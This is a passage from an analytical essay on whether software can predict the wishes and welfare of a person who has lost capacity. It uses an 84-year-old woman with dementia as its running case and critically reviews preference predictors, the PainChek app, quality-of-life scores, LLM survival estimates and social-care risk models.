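If relatives are wrong about a third of the time, statistics about strangers might predict a patient's wishes as well as they do. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this with a simple rule. They worked out from American opinion polls that most people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise refuse it. They applied this rule to the scenarios in the earlier studies that gave enough detail. It matched patients' answers in 78.5 per cent of cases, against 78.4 per cent for the surrogates. Both scores were higher than relatives' overall accuracy of 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

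The rule treated all patients alike. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, the Patient Preference Predictor. As Funer and Hempeler describe it in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), researchers would first survey many people about what they would want in various medical situations and record each person's age, education, religion, health, attitudes and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then estimate which characteristics go with which answers. When a patient lost capacity and nobody knew her wishes, a clinician would enter her characteristics and medical situation, and the model would return a probability. It might estimate that 90 per cent of people like her would not want antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease.

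Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the result. The doctor and the family could discuss it, follow it unless the surrogate objects (a weak default), or follow it unless there is a compelling reason not to (a strong default). The same 90 per cent result would be decision support if they only discussed it, but would come close to an automated decision if they used it as a strong default.

### Predicting from her own words

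*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a predictor, the P4, that would use evidence about the individual patient. Its developers would start with a general-purpose LLM. With permission from the patient or, failing that, her surrogate, they would collect material such as emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. They would then fine-tune the model, or train it further on this material, so that its output reflects how the patient writes and, they hope, what she values. They could give a medical questionnaire more weight than her shopping history by training the model on the questionnaire more times.

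The doctor or the family could then ask the model questions. Earp and colleagues want it to estimate which treatment she would prefer and how she would want others to make the decision, for example how much say her family should have. They also want it to estimate how certain she would be about each preference and how strongly she would feel about it.

Another way to personalise a predictor is to ask the person to make hypothetical choices while she still can. In a discrete choice experiment, she chooses repeatedly between options that differ in several respects, and her choices show how much of one thing she would give up for another. Mrs Hale might have been asked to choose between staying in her own house, with a one-in-three yearly risk of a serious fall, and moving to a safe care home that doesn't take cats. The next question might halve the risk or let her bring the cat. With enough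 answers, a model could estimate how much risk she would accept to keep her cat, and use that to predict her choice about a care home she was never asked about.

A team at the National University of Singapore is developing a similar tool. According to its *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project page, an LLM will learn from structured scenarios how a person's priorities shift between longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. It will then suggest treatment choices in new scenarios and show which values led to each suggestion. The tool shares a name with the 2024 proposal, but it would rely on answers people give for this purpose and much less on old emails.

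### What the tests counted as the truth

The largest machine-learning test is a Swiss study, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025), which used data on 1,811 people from the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. Three models predicted whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic facts, another used information that a health record would probably contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which tests each model on people left out of its training data. The highest average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted better than the participants' own partners.

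The comparison with partners is the most useful part of this result, because the model and the partners were predicting the same people's answers to the same question. The best model's 70.6 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because many people give the same answer. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* reports that 58.6 per cent of 1,430 Swiss respondents to the same survey, aged 58 and over, wanted CPR. The two samples are not identical, but if the proportions are similar, predicting "yes" for everybody would be right about 59 per cent of the time, and the best model would add about 12 percentage points. In the same survey, 92.2 per cent of people would forgo life-prolonging treatment if there were a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. A program that predicted this choice for everybody would be right about 92 per cent of the time without using any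 information about the individual.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports that a personalised system agreed with what participants wanted in 86.7 per cent of cases, a figure also given on the Singapore project's page. Fifteen people aged 40 and over each trained an LLM-based agent as their proxy and took it through five scenarios about CPR, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with the family in dispute. The result therefore rests on at most 75 decisions, and the study didn't compare the agent with relatives. Participants had also set out their preferences at the start of each round, so the agent was working from fresh answers about the subject being tested. The result is promising for a prototype, but it can't show how well such an agent would do five years later with an illness nobody had mentioned.

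For *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues wrote scenarios in 2024 about 50 imaginary people who needed an urgent decision in critical care. They gave each person five profiles of values, in formats that ranged from numerical rankings to short narratives. LLMs had to identify the treatment in question, which they did correctly in 44 of the 50 scenarios, and then make a recommendation. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. The measure of success was therefore expert opinion about how well a recommendation fitted a written profile. The experiment tested whether an LLM can apply a statement of values, which is useful when someone has left one, but not whether it can work out the values of someone who has not.

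It is also unclear how much an LLM learns from a handful of someone's answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng had GPT-4 predict the choices of simulated patients. Accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample questions to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a similar test on moral choices about allocating kidneys. Showing LLMs 20 of a person's decisions hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82 per cent accuracy when respondents had to choose one patient or the other, so the answers contained enough information to personalise a prediction, but the LLMs were not extracting it. Newer models may do better, but they would need to be tested.

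None of these experiments compared a prediction with the choice a real person made when the situation arose, and none was about decisions on where to live.

### When the daughter and the software agree

Suppose the social worker has both the daughter's prediction and a predictor's. There are two options, and before seeing the predictions, the social worker thinks Mrs Hale is equally likely to have wanted either. The daughter is right 68 per cent of the time and the predictor 75 per cent, an invented figure slightly better than the Swiss result. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so the predictor is no more likely to be wrong when the daughter is wrong. In 100 such cases, the results would be as follows.

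| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daughter right | 51 | 17 |
| Daughter wrong | 24 | 8 |

They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 59 of the 100 cases. They are right in 51 of those 59, so the social worker can be 86 per cent confident when they agree. In the other 41 cases they disagree, and the predictor is right in 24, or 59 per cent.

If the social worker followed the predictor every time, she would be right in 75 cases. Listening to the daughter as well does not raise that number, because the predictor is still more likely to be right when they disagree. But she now knows which 41 cases are close to a coin toss, and can spend her time on those, perhaps by tracing an old friend or visiting again.

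The daughter's and the predictor's errors are probably not fully independent. A daughter who isn't sure what her mother would want may fall back on what most people want, which is also what a population-level predictor estimates. Earp and colleagues suggest that one version of the P4 could learn from relatives' answers, in which case its prediction would partly repeat the daughter's. If Mrs Hale had an unusual wish that she had told nobody, both would probably miss it. Suppose each is as accurate as before, but both are wrong in 14 cases instead of 8. They then agree in 71 cases and are right in only 80 per cent of them. At the extreme, where the predictor is wrong only when the daughter is wrong too, they agree in 93 cases and are right in 73 per cent of them. That is slightly worse than the predictor's overall record, so their agreement would be no reason for extra confidence.

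These figures also depend on the assumption of equal starting odds. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of people in Mrs Hale's position would choose to go home, and that the daughter and the predictor are each as accurate for people who want to go home as for those who want the care home. When both independently predict that she would have chosen to go home, they are right 96 per cent of the time, but when both predict the care home, they are right only 61 per cent of the time.

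### Is accuracy enough?

Some critics would object to a population-level predictor even if it were much more accurate than that, because it uses evidence about other people. Earp and colleagues report the philosopher Stephen John's argument that a decision for a formerly autonomous person should draw on the reasons and evidence that the person would have considered. Mrs Hale would probably not have chosen where to live by looking up what other women of 84 prefer. Section 4 reflects a similar concern when it prohibits conclusions based merely on age or condition.

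The objection is strong if the statistic replaces something known about Mrs Hale herself, such as her remark about care homes. It is weaker when there is no such evidence, because relatives and doctors then have to guess from their own impressions of what people want, and a survey is a better record of that.

The P4 is meant to avoid the objection by using the person's own material, but critics replied that even a correct guess based on it might not respect her autonomy. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer all the published criticisms they could find. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who also worked on the Swiss study, had argued that respecting someone means understanding the reasoning behind her preferences, which takes experience of her as a person. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether Grandpa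 would want treatment in a coma even if nobody knows why. They add that a P4 could give reasons, for example that in June 1990 John wrote to a friend whose father could not speak after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive like that.

The example helps them less than it seems to. An LLM can give a convincing reason that played no part in its prediction, so the family would need to see the email itself, and it is then unclear what the prediction would add.

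Another critic, Ben Schwan, asked whether a P4 should predict what the person would choose or what would fit her deepest values. These can differ, as when someone terrified of needles refuses an injection she knows she needs. Earp and colleagues choose values, and say that doctors should not withhold injected medicine from an unconscious patient because the patient fears needles. That seems right, but it makes the predictor harder to test. The Swiss study scored its models against what people said they would choose, including any choices they made out of fear, and there is no similar record of people's deepest values to score a model against.

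### Wishes that change

A predictor could be right about what Mrs Hale wanted at 75 and still be a poor guide to what to do now that she is 84. If the social worker took her to the care home for a trial week, she might sit in the garden with another resident, eat properly for the first time in a month and not ask to leave. She had capacity and knew her own mind when she dreaded care homes, but she will have to live with the decision as she is now.

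Some argue that the earlier wish should prevail because people are entitled to shape their whole lives, including the years when they can no longer explain what mattered to them. Mrs Hale may have cared where her life ended, whether or not she would notice. On this view, her contentment in the garden partly reflects what dementia has taken from her. Others reply that it would be cruel to move a contented woman from a place she likes for the sake of a value she no longer holds. They can also question how much she knew when she formed that value. Herington and Kluger, two of the critics Earp and colleagues answer, observe that patients are often poor at predicting their own future preferences.

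That last point also applies to the data. Many of the Swiss respondents who would forgo treatment if they risked permanent mental incapacity were presumably imagining that state without having experienced it. A predictor trained on their answers would apply healthy people's views of dementia to people who have it. Asking people with early dementia, who can still answer and know something of the condition, would help show how far their views differ from those of healthy people.

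The P4 is designed to predict the preferences the patient had when she was last autonomous. Earp and colleagues accept that doctors should also ask about her present attitudes, both as clues to the earlier ones and because they may deserve consideration in their own right. In a file, a predicted 82 per cent chance that she would refuse might look like much stronger evidence than a carer's note that she seemed settled. The Act requires the social worker to consider both, and the percentage does not determine how much weight each should carry.

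Developers could ask people in advance what should happen if their wishes change. For example, they might ask, "If you were happy in a care home that you would hate now, should we move you?" The answer would be well worth knowing, though it would still come from the person as they were before their wishes changed.

### Thin records and plausible answers

A personalised predictor needs material from the person, and people leave very different amounts of it. A retired journalist might have written thousands of emails, while Mrs Hale may have left some birthday cards and a shopping list. Some people have many social media posts, but these often show the life they wanted others to see. Earp and colleagues reply that people could exclude sources they don't trust, and that people are also tempted to give respectable answers in traditional planning conversations. They note that hospitals could run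 openly available models on their own computers, which would ease concerns about sending private letters elsewhere.

Medical records are not a safe alternative. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a multicentre study in which the orders in patients' notes matched the end-of-life care the patients said they wanted in only 30.2 per cent of cases. A model trained on those orders would often learn other people's decisions rather than the patients' wishes.

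The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin doubts that the P4 is technically feasible. Small changes in how someone words a question, such as making it more polite, can change an LLM's answer substantially, so it is hard to say which answer is the model's prediction about the patient. Sharadin also argues that producing text like the patient's is a different task from predicting her medical choices. For example, some of the early evidence for the P4 came from an LLM fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings. It produced answers convincingly like his, but nobody had tested whether it could predict his medical choices, such as whether he would want dialysis.

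Earp and colleagues respond that better prompting methods can reduce the instability, that wording affects people's answers too, and that the way to find out is to build a P4 and test it. They cite the Swiss study as an encouraging prototype, but its models used survey data and did not involve fine-tuning an LLM, so it does not answer Sharadin's doubts. They also cite researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind who built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's answers to a social survey about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. Earp and colleagues then imagine a medical version with "something like 85% accuracy", but the 85 per cent in the study is relative to people's own consistency. If people gave the same answer 80 per cent of the time, for example, the simulation would match them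 on 68 per cent of questions, which is the accuracy surrogates already achieve.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma. If the patient's records contain something directly relevant to the decision, the family should read it for themselves, because fine-tuning strips out when she said it, to whom, and whether she was joking. If the records contain nothing directly relevant, the model will still produce an answer in something like her voice, filling the gap with patterns from its general training. That would again be population-level prediction, but the family might not realise it.

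Her alternative is the Patient Preference Retriever, a search tool that would find relevant statements in the person's records and show them word for word, with their date, source and context. It would sort the statements into those for and against a treatment and leave the judgement to the family and the doctors. This would suit Mrs Hale's social worker, who needs the context of the remark about care homes. The tool could still miss a relevant letter or sort an ambivalent one wrongly, but people can check what it finds.

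The dilemma is a strong objection to a P4 that learns from old emails. It is weaker against one that learns from a person's answers to hypothetical choices, because those answers can be partial evidence. Forty answers about risk, pain and independence may include nothing about the decision at hand, and no relative could combine them unaided, but together they may be good evidence of what the person would choose. The P4 would then be predicting from the person's own values, and no search could retrieve that prediction. It is not yet known whether this works outside a small study.

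### Predictions within a best-interests decision

Most of this debate assumes that the aim is substituted judgement. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that predictors could be useful even to someone who accepts a very strong version of the objection to impersonal evidence. In intensive care, doctors and families often have to decide by the patient's best interests, and the researchers argue that predictions could make these decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster. Developers could improve the technology in this less controversial role before anyone used it for substituted judgement.

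The argument depends on what "best interests" means. In the hierarchy that Funer and Hempeler describe, which is widely accepted in medical ethics, best interests is the last resort when nobody knows anything about the patient's values. The surrogate then chooses what a reasonable person would prefer, and information about what most people prefer is the right kind for that choice. English law uses the term differently, since the court in *Aintree* rejected the reasonable patient as the test. A population-level prediction could still help when Mrs Hale's own views are impossible to discover, but the social worker could not treat it as the answer.

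Relatives seem willing to use predictors if they stay in charge of them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea, though many thought that surrogates should decide how to use the result. Some worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups. The other five said they would not use a predictor because they had decided by the patient's best interests. In the view of Weissglass and colleagues, deciding by best interests is a reason to consult a predictor, so either those five dismissed it too quickly or they took best interests to mean more than what most people want.

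### Asking while the person can still answer

Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when there is nothing else, but they would put at least as much effort into advance care planning, in which people discuss and record their wishes before they lose capacity. They argue that a recorded wish is better evidence than an inference, and that someone who writes an advance directive is also making a choice, which others can act on with her authority. In England, a valid advance decision to refuse a treatment binds doctors if it applies to the situation, which even an accurate prediction could not do.

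Software can help people plan their future care. PREPARE for Your Care, an American website, takes users through their values and preferences, helps them talk to relatives and doctors, and produces a document. The DiAD app simulates future health states so that users can consider what they would find acceptable. Online registries make directives easier to find in an emergency. An LLM could explain a treatment in simpler words or point out conflicts between someone's instructions. Funer and Hempeler cite a review in which web-based programs increased people's knowledge and led more of them to record their wishes. They also warn that such tools can steer users towards particular choices or give them false information.

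Supporters of prediction reply that doctors have promoted advance planning for decades and most people still don't do it. Earp and colleagues cite a research summary that found no evidence that planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match the patient's goals. That is a serious problem for anyone who sees planning as the whole solution. But part of the problem is that documents are lost, vague or unread, and a hospital that ignores a directive could ignore a prediction too.

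Some people also have nobody to speak for them. Six of the 15 participants in the study by Sim and colleagues could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy. Some participants wanted the agent to help them reflect or to defend their wishes in a dispute. Others would have let it act as their proxy if a human approved the decision.

Several writers have suggested using predictions to help people plan while they still have capacity. The software drafts an advance directive from the information it has about the person, and she corrects it. The corrected document records her own choice, and the corrections show how well the software predicts her. A tired or deferential person might sign the draft without correcting it, so someone should discuss it with her, and ask her the important questions before she sees the software's answers. For someone recently diagnosed with dementia, that conversation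 could include where she would want to live, whether she would accept a care home that let her keep her cat, and what others should do if she later seemed happy somewhere she had said she would never go.

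## Can a machine assess someone's welfare and predict what will help?

The social worker could have a complete record of Mrs Hale's wishes and still not know whether Mrs Hale is in pain on the ward, or how she would get on at home compared with the care home. Software could help with these questions about her welfare by measuring how she is now, predicting what would happen to her under each option, or judging whether that outcome would be good for her. A tool can do one of these tasks well and still be useless for the others. A fall-risk score, for instance, predicts one kind of harm but doesn't measure how she feels today.

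### Reading pain from a face

People with advanced dementia often can't say that something hurts. They may shout, push carers away or stop eating, and staff who miss the pain may give them antipsychotic drugs for the behaviour. Up to 80 per cent of people with dementia in care homes have acute or chronic pain, according to Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021) in *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek in UK Aged Care Residents*.

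PainChek is a phone and tablet app that care staff use to estimate pain in people who can't report it. The carer points the camera at the person's face for three seconds, and software looks for nine small muscle movements that researchers associate with pain, such as lowering the brow, tightening the eyelids or wrinkling the nose. The carer then answers yes or no to 33 questions about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body, such as whether they are groaning, guarding part of their body or sweating. Each sign adds one point. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain, and 16 to 42 severe pain.

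The artificial intelligence supplies at most 9 of the 42 points. A face showing all nine signs would count as mild pain on its own, and the carer would have to tick three more boxes to make it moderate. Some of the carer's boxes, such as confusion or having a painful medical condition, are not in themselves signs of pain. A resident with dementia and arthritis may therefore start with two points on a comfortable day, which the cut-off of seven allows for.

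The app also adds a point for resisting care. It would have done so when RW clamped his mouth shut in hospital, whatever his reason. The app only counts signs, so the carer has to work out what caused them.

Nursing homes use the PainChek app on a large scale. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* analyses 2,125,022 assessments that staff carried out on 89,230 residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom between February 2018 and June 2023.

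### Checking one observer against another

Nobody has an independent record of how much pain a person is in if she can't describe it, so researchers compare PainChek with older checklists that a nurse fills in by watching the patient.

Babicova and colleagues tested the app in one UK care home with 22 residents who had moderate or severe dementia and a painful condition. In 302 paired assessments, a researcher used the app while a nurse who had worked there for six years used a checklist called the Abbey Pain Scale. Neither saw the other's result. The correlation between the two scores was 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly.

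That figure is high, but PainChek's cut-offs come from earlier comparisons with the Abbey scale, and both tools look for similar signs. The researchers also excluded people with Parkinson's disease and anyone who couldn't move their face normally, such as some stroke survivors, so the result doesn't cover the people whose faces would be hardest for the software to read. Two of the five researchers, Kreshnik Hoti and Jeffery Hughes, had co-written *A Technical Note on the PainChek System* (Atee, Hoti and Hughes, 2018) and worked on the technology's early validation studies. A care provider should look for evidence from people with less of a stake in the product and ask who paid for each study.

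*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients with dementia* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) reports a harder test in two London hospitals. The paper shares no authors with the technical note. The test included 63 patients, whom staff had usually known for days rather than years. The app's scores correlated well with a checklist called PAINAD just after patients had moved (0.79), but less well when they were resting (0.53). Movement tends to bring out pain, so every observational tool has more trouble with someone lying still.

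Two trained raters also used the app on the same patient at the same time. At rest, they put the patient in the same pain category 78 per cent of the time. But about 86 per cent of readings at rest were "no pain", so two raters who assigned categories at random in those proportions would have agreed about 75 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15. Another statistic, designed for such lopsided data, was 0.76. The raters' total scores correlated at 0.71, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. The app's reliability at rest therefore looks good or poor depending on the statistic, and the study had too few patients in pain to determine which is right.

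More worryingly for a nurse, the tools differed in how often they detected pain. At rest, PAINAD put 25 of the 63 patients above its threshold, and the Abbey scale found at least mild pain in 27. PainChek found at least mild pain in only 17 of 120 readings, or 14 per cent. Two scores can correlate strongly even if one tool has a much higher threshold than the other. Whether a nurse offers Mrs Hale a painkiller could therefore depend on which tool the ward uses.

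The comparisons also do not show which tool is right. Sampson and colleagues call the patient's own report the gold standard, but could not use it because their patients had dementia. *Faces of Pain in Dementia*, a study of PainChek's facial readings, rejects that standard for people with advanced dementia, on the grounds that their reports of pain are often unreliable. On either view, a match with a nurse's checklist is evidence that the app detects what a nurse would, but the nurse can be wrong. A more informative test would be whether residents become calmer when staff treat pain that the app has detected. In 2021, Babicova and colleagues knew of no published study of the app's effect on clinical outcomes, although there were plans to examine it in an Australian trial.

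The app can still help a busy carer by prompting them to look properly and answer the same questions every time. The face scan also doesn't depend on knowing the person. In London, the raters agreed more often when the researchers left out six items that require a week's knowledge of the patient, such as changes in sleep or routine. Mrs Hale's social worker would learn little from a single reading, but a series taken before and after a painkiller might explain why Mrs Hale has stopped walking.

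### Scoring quality of life

Welfare includes more than pain. The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), from the University of Kent, is a questionnaire about the parts of life that care services can affect. It covers control over daily life, personal cleanliness, food and drink, safety, social contact, how people spend their time, the comfort of their home, and whether the way others help them preserves their dignity. For each, the person chooses one of four levels, from ideal to seriously lacking. A formula weights the answers and combines them into one score.

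A computer can do that sum instantly, but choosing the weights and getting the answers are difficult. ASCOT's weights come from surveys of how people trade one part of life against another, so the total reflects what people in general would think of Mrs Hale's situation. Two places might get the same score, one because it is safe and the other because it lets her run her own day, even though she would be far happier in the second. The social worker would do better to read the separate answers and ask which matter most to Mrs Hale.

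If Mrs Hale can't answer, someone else has to give a proxy rating on her behalf. Her daughter could report how she thinks her mother's life is going or how she thinks her mother would describe it, which are different questions. Relatives and care staff commonly rate the quality of life of people with dementia lower than those people do themselves. The person may be unaware of what she has lost, or the relative may be partly reporting their own grief or exhaustion, and the rating alone doesn't show which. Proxies are probably more reliable about things they can see, such as whether someone is clean and fed, than about whether she feels in control of her life.

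Automating welfare assessments would not remove the bias in human ones. Suppose a developer trained a model to estimate quality of life from care notes, using scores given by relatives and staff as the correct answers. Even a very accurate model would only be predicting those scores. If relatives and staff underestimate the quality of life of people with dementia, the model's estimates will also be too low.

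### How long someone will live

To compare the options, the social worker also needs to know what is likely to happen under each. Medical prognosis is a promising use of software, and Derick Wade sees it as the area where algorithms could contribute in his 2023 commentary, *Artificial Intelligence algorithms cannot recommend a best interests decision*. Survival is also one of the easiest outcomes to check, because a death has a definite date that needs no interpretation.

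Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, tested whether a general-purpose LLM could predict how long people with cancer would live. They used records of people with lung, breast, bowel, pancreatic or prostate cancer from two American sources, a public research dataset and a private network of 51 hospitals. A program turned each patient's data into a short description, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol estimated the probability that the patient would still be alive at each six-month mark over ten years. The researchers compared these estimates with those of a random survival forest, a statistical model built from many decision trees, which they trained separately for each cancer and dataset.

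The LLM had no such training, but its estimates of survival time were often nearly as good. For lung cancer in the public dataset, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the specialised model. For prostate cancer in the same dataset, the LLM did better, with an average error of 5.5 years compared with 6.6. Many of the patients were still alive when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate when they would die. Even allowing for that, neither method could predict an individual patient's survival time accurately enough to plan around.

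The LLM was consistently worse at ranking patients by risk. The usual measure, the concordance index, is roughly the share of patient pairs in which the model correctly identifies who will die first, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For the same prostate patients, the LLM scored 0.75 and the specialised model 0.82. A hospital using the LLM might therefore estimate a typical patient's survival reasonably well but still choose the wrong patients for urgent attention.

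A model also needs to be well calibrated, meaning that if it gives a group of people a 70 per cent chance of living two years, about 70 per cent of them do. The LLM's calibration was usually poor, but the paper is inconsistent about whether there were exceptions. According to its results section, the LLM failed the calibration test for every cancer in both datasets. According to its discussion, bowel and prostate cancer in the hospital network were exceptions. The LLM also increasingly underestimated survival over longer periods. This could do harm if a family and a doctor were deciding whether a burdensome treatment was worth it, because the time to be gained would look shorter than it is.

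These results are impressive for a model that nobody trained for the task, but they concern cancer and don't show how well an LLM would do with an 84-year-old who has dementia. Survival is also rarely the main question when deciding where someone should live. Mrs Hale's social worker wants to know whether she will eat, sleep, fall or become lonely, which depends much more on the people around her than survival does.

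### Predicting how a life will go

In 2017, the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge invited researchers to predict how American children and their households would be doing when the children were 15. The data came from a study of children born in large cities around 2000, whose families had answered questions at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. The six outcomes included school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship. According to *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), the organisers released the outcomes for 2,121 of the 4,242 families for building models, used another 530 to give competitors feedback, and kept back the remaining 1,591 for the final test.

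*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams had thousands of facts about each family, but their best predictions of life outcomes were only slightly better than those of a simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert. For several outcomes, the best models reached an R² of about 0.2, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025). R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everybody. At 0.2, the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than at 0. The size of the error also depended far more on the family than on the method, so every team tended to predict poorly for the same families.

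In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried 484 outcomes from the same study, in case the earlier six had been an unlucky choice. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the selected model was no better than predicting the average. A regression using only the most useful fact did almost as well, with a median difference in R² of 0.01. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight, household income and whether the child's parents were married to each other, which either change slowly or follow a known course. The results are provisional, because the researchers have so far used only half the data and are keeping the rest for a final check.

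For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families, including some whose children's grades the best model had predicted badly. According to Cantrell and colleagues' summary, part of the explanation is that small differences between people can grow over time and that important events can intervene. In Mrs Hale's case, such an event might be the neighbour's hip operation or the arrival of a care worker who knows the same hymns.

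Mrs Hale's future should be easier to predict than a nine-year-old's in some respects. The social worker is looking ahead months rather than six years, and Cantrell and colleagues expect predictions to be more accurate over shorter periods. Public agencies also often hold records on far more people than the survey covered, but those records may contain less about each person. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study in which data from a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large population register did, mainly because the survey included a question about whether people intended to have children. A short conversation with the daughter about how long she can keep visiting every evening might similarly be more informative than years of service records.

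### Models built for social workers

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, tested prediction in a setting closer to the social worker's. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results. The researchers built models in four English local authorities for points where a social worker has to decide whether to intervene in a child's case. The models predicted eight outcomes, two chosen by practitioners in each authority. Most were about whether the case would later escalate, for example to a child protection plan or to the child going into care. The researchers tried different versions of each model, including some that used the text of social workers' reports.

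The researchers decided in advance that a model would need to score at least 0.65 for average precision, which measures how well it picks out the cases at risk on a scale from 0 to 1. They considered even this threshold too low for real use, but none of the 24 models reached it. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their warnings were wrong. Adding the text of reports improved the predictions in some cases and worsened them in others. Michael Sanders, one of the researchers, suggested that old reports are a poor guide to new cases because staff and ways of working change.

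Ten of the models did pass 0.65 on another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks at-risk cases above the others. The researchers called this an easy win, because it mostly reflected correct answers about the many children who were not at risk. Seven of the eight outcomes occurred in only 2 to 7 per cent of cases. If an outcome occurs in 5 per cent of cases, a program that never raises an alarm is right 95 per cent of the time, so a council has little reason to be impressed by a supplier's claim of high accuracy.

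Wajid Shafiq, chief executive of Xantura, which sells predictive systems to councils, pointed out in reply that the researchers had not concluded that machine learning could never work in children's social care. Today's LLMs also handle case notes much better than the 2020 models did. But newer models would still learn from old reports, and it is up to their sellers to show that they work. Hackney council dropped Xantura's system in 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits".

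### What a warning means for one person

Rare outcomes are hard to predict accurately, even with a fairly good model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a council screens 1,000 older people, 10 per cent of whom will come to serious harm at home over the next year. Its tool has a sensitivity of 70 per cent, meaning it flags 70 per cent of the people who will come to harm, and a specificity of 80 per cent, meaning it leaves 80 per cent of the others unflagged.

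| | Will come to harm | Will not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 people with a flag, 70 (28 per cent) come to harm. If Mrs Hale is one of the 250 and the social worker knows nothing else about her, the flag raises her estimated risk from 10 to 28 per cent, so she will probably still be fine. Without a flag, her risk would be 4 per cent, but 30 unflagged people come to harm, and a social worker who visited only flagged people would miss all of them.

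The result also depends on how common the harm is in the group (the base rate). If only 2 per cent came to harm and the tool's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag 210 people, of whom 14, or 7 per cent, would come to harm. A council that adopts a tool tested on recent hospital patients and applies it to everyone over 80 could get far more false alarms than it would expect from the tests.

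Whether 180 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the council does when someone is flagged. If it phones them and offers a personal alarm, the 180 people flagged wrongly lose very little. If it moves everyone flagged into a care home, 180 people leave their homes to avoid harm that would not have happened.

### What would happen if she moved?

Moving the other 70 would not necessarily protect them either, because people also fall in care homes. The 28 per cent estimates Mrs Hale's risk at home, so the social worker also needs to know her risk in the care home to decide whether a move would make her safer. If that were 20 per cent (also an invented figure), about 8 fewer people would come to harm for every 100 like her who moved. The move would make no difference to whether the other 92 came to harm.

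A predictive model does not normally show whether a person would fare better in a care home or at home. The people in past records who moved into care homes often had no daughter nearby or were frailer than those who stayed at home. If they came to harm more often, a model could learn to associate care homes with harm even if the homes had made them safer. Researchers can try to adjust for such differences, but some of them, such as how well a family copes, may be missing from the records. A randomised trial would solve the problem, but few families would agree to have a parent's living arrangements chosen at random.

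The records can mislead in other ways. Care-home staff usually log falls, but nobody may hear about a fall at home if the person gets up by herself. A model trained on recorded falls would therefore tend to underestimate the risk of falling at home. Hospital admissions are easier to count, but they depend on someone calling an ambulance. Mrs Hale's neighbour has a key, so Mrs Hale may be more likely to appear in the admissions data than a woman who lies on the floor all night and tells nobody.

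In medicine, a prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts. If doctors stop treating patients whose predicted survival is short, those patients may die sooner, and the next version of the model will be trained on data showing that similar patients do badly. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues warn that clinicians or insurers could use survival predictions to deny care.

To train a model to predict whether someone will regain capacity, researchers would need data on many people whom professionals had assessed twice on the same kind of decision. A hospital could train a model to estimate how quickly delirium clears after an infection, but a note that a patient is "less confused" doesn't establish that she can weigh up where to live. Instead of relying on a prediction, the social worker can assess Mrs Hale again during a temporary arrangement.

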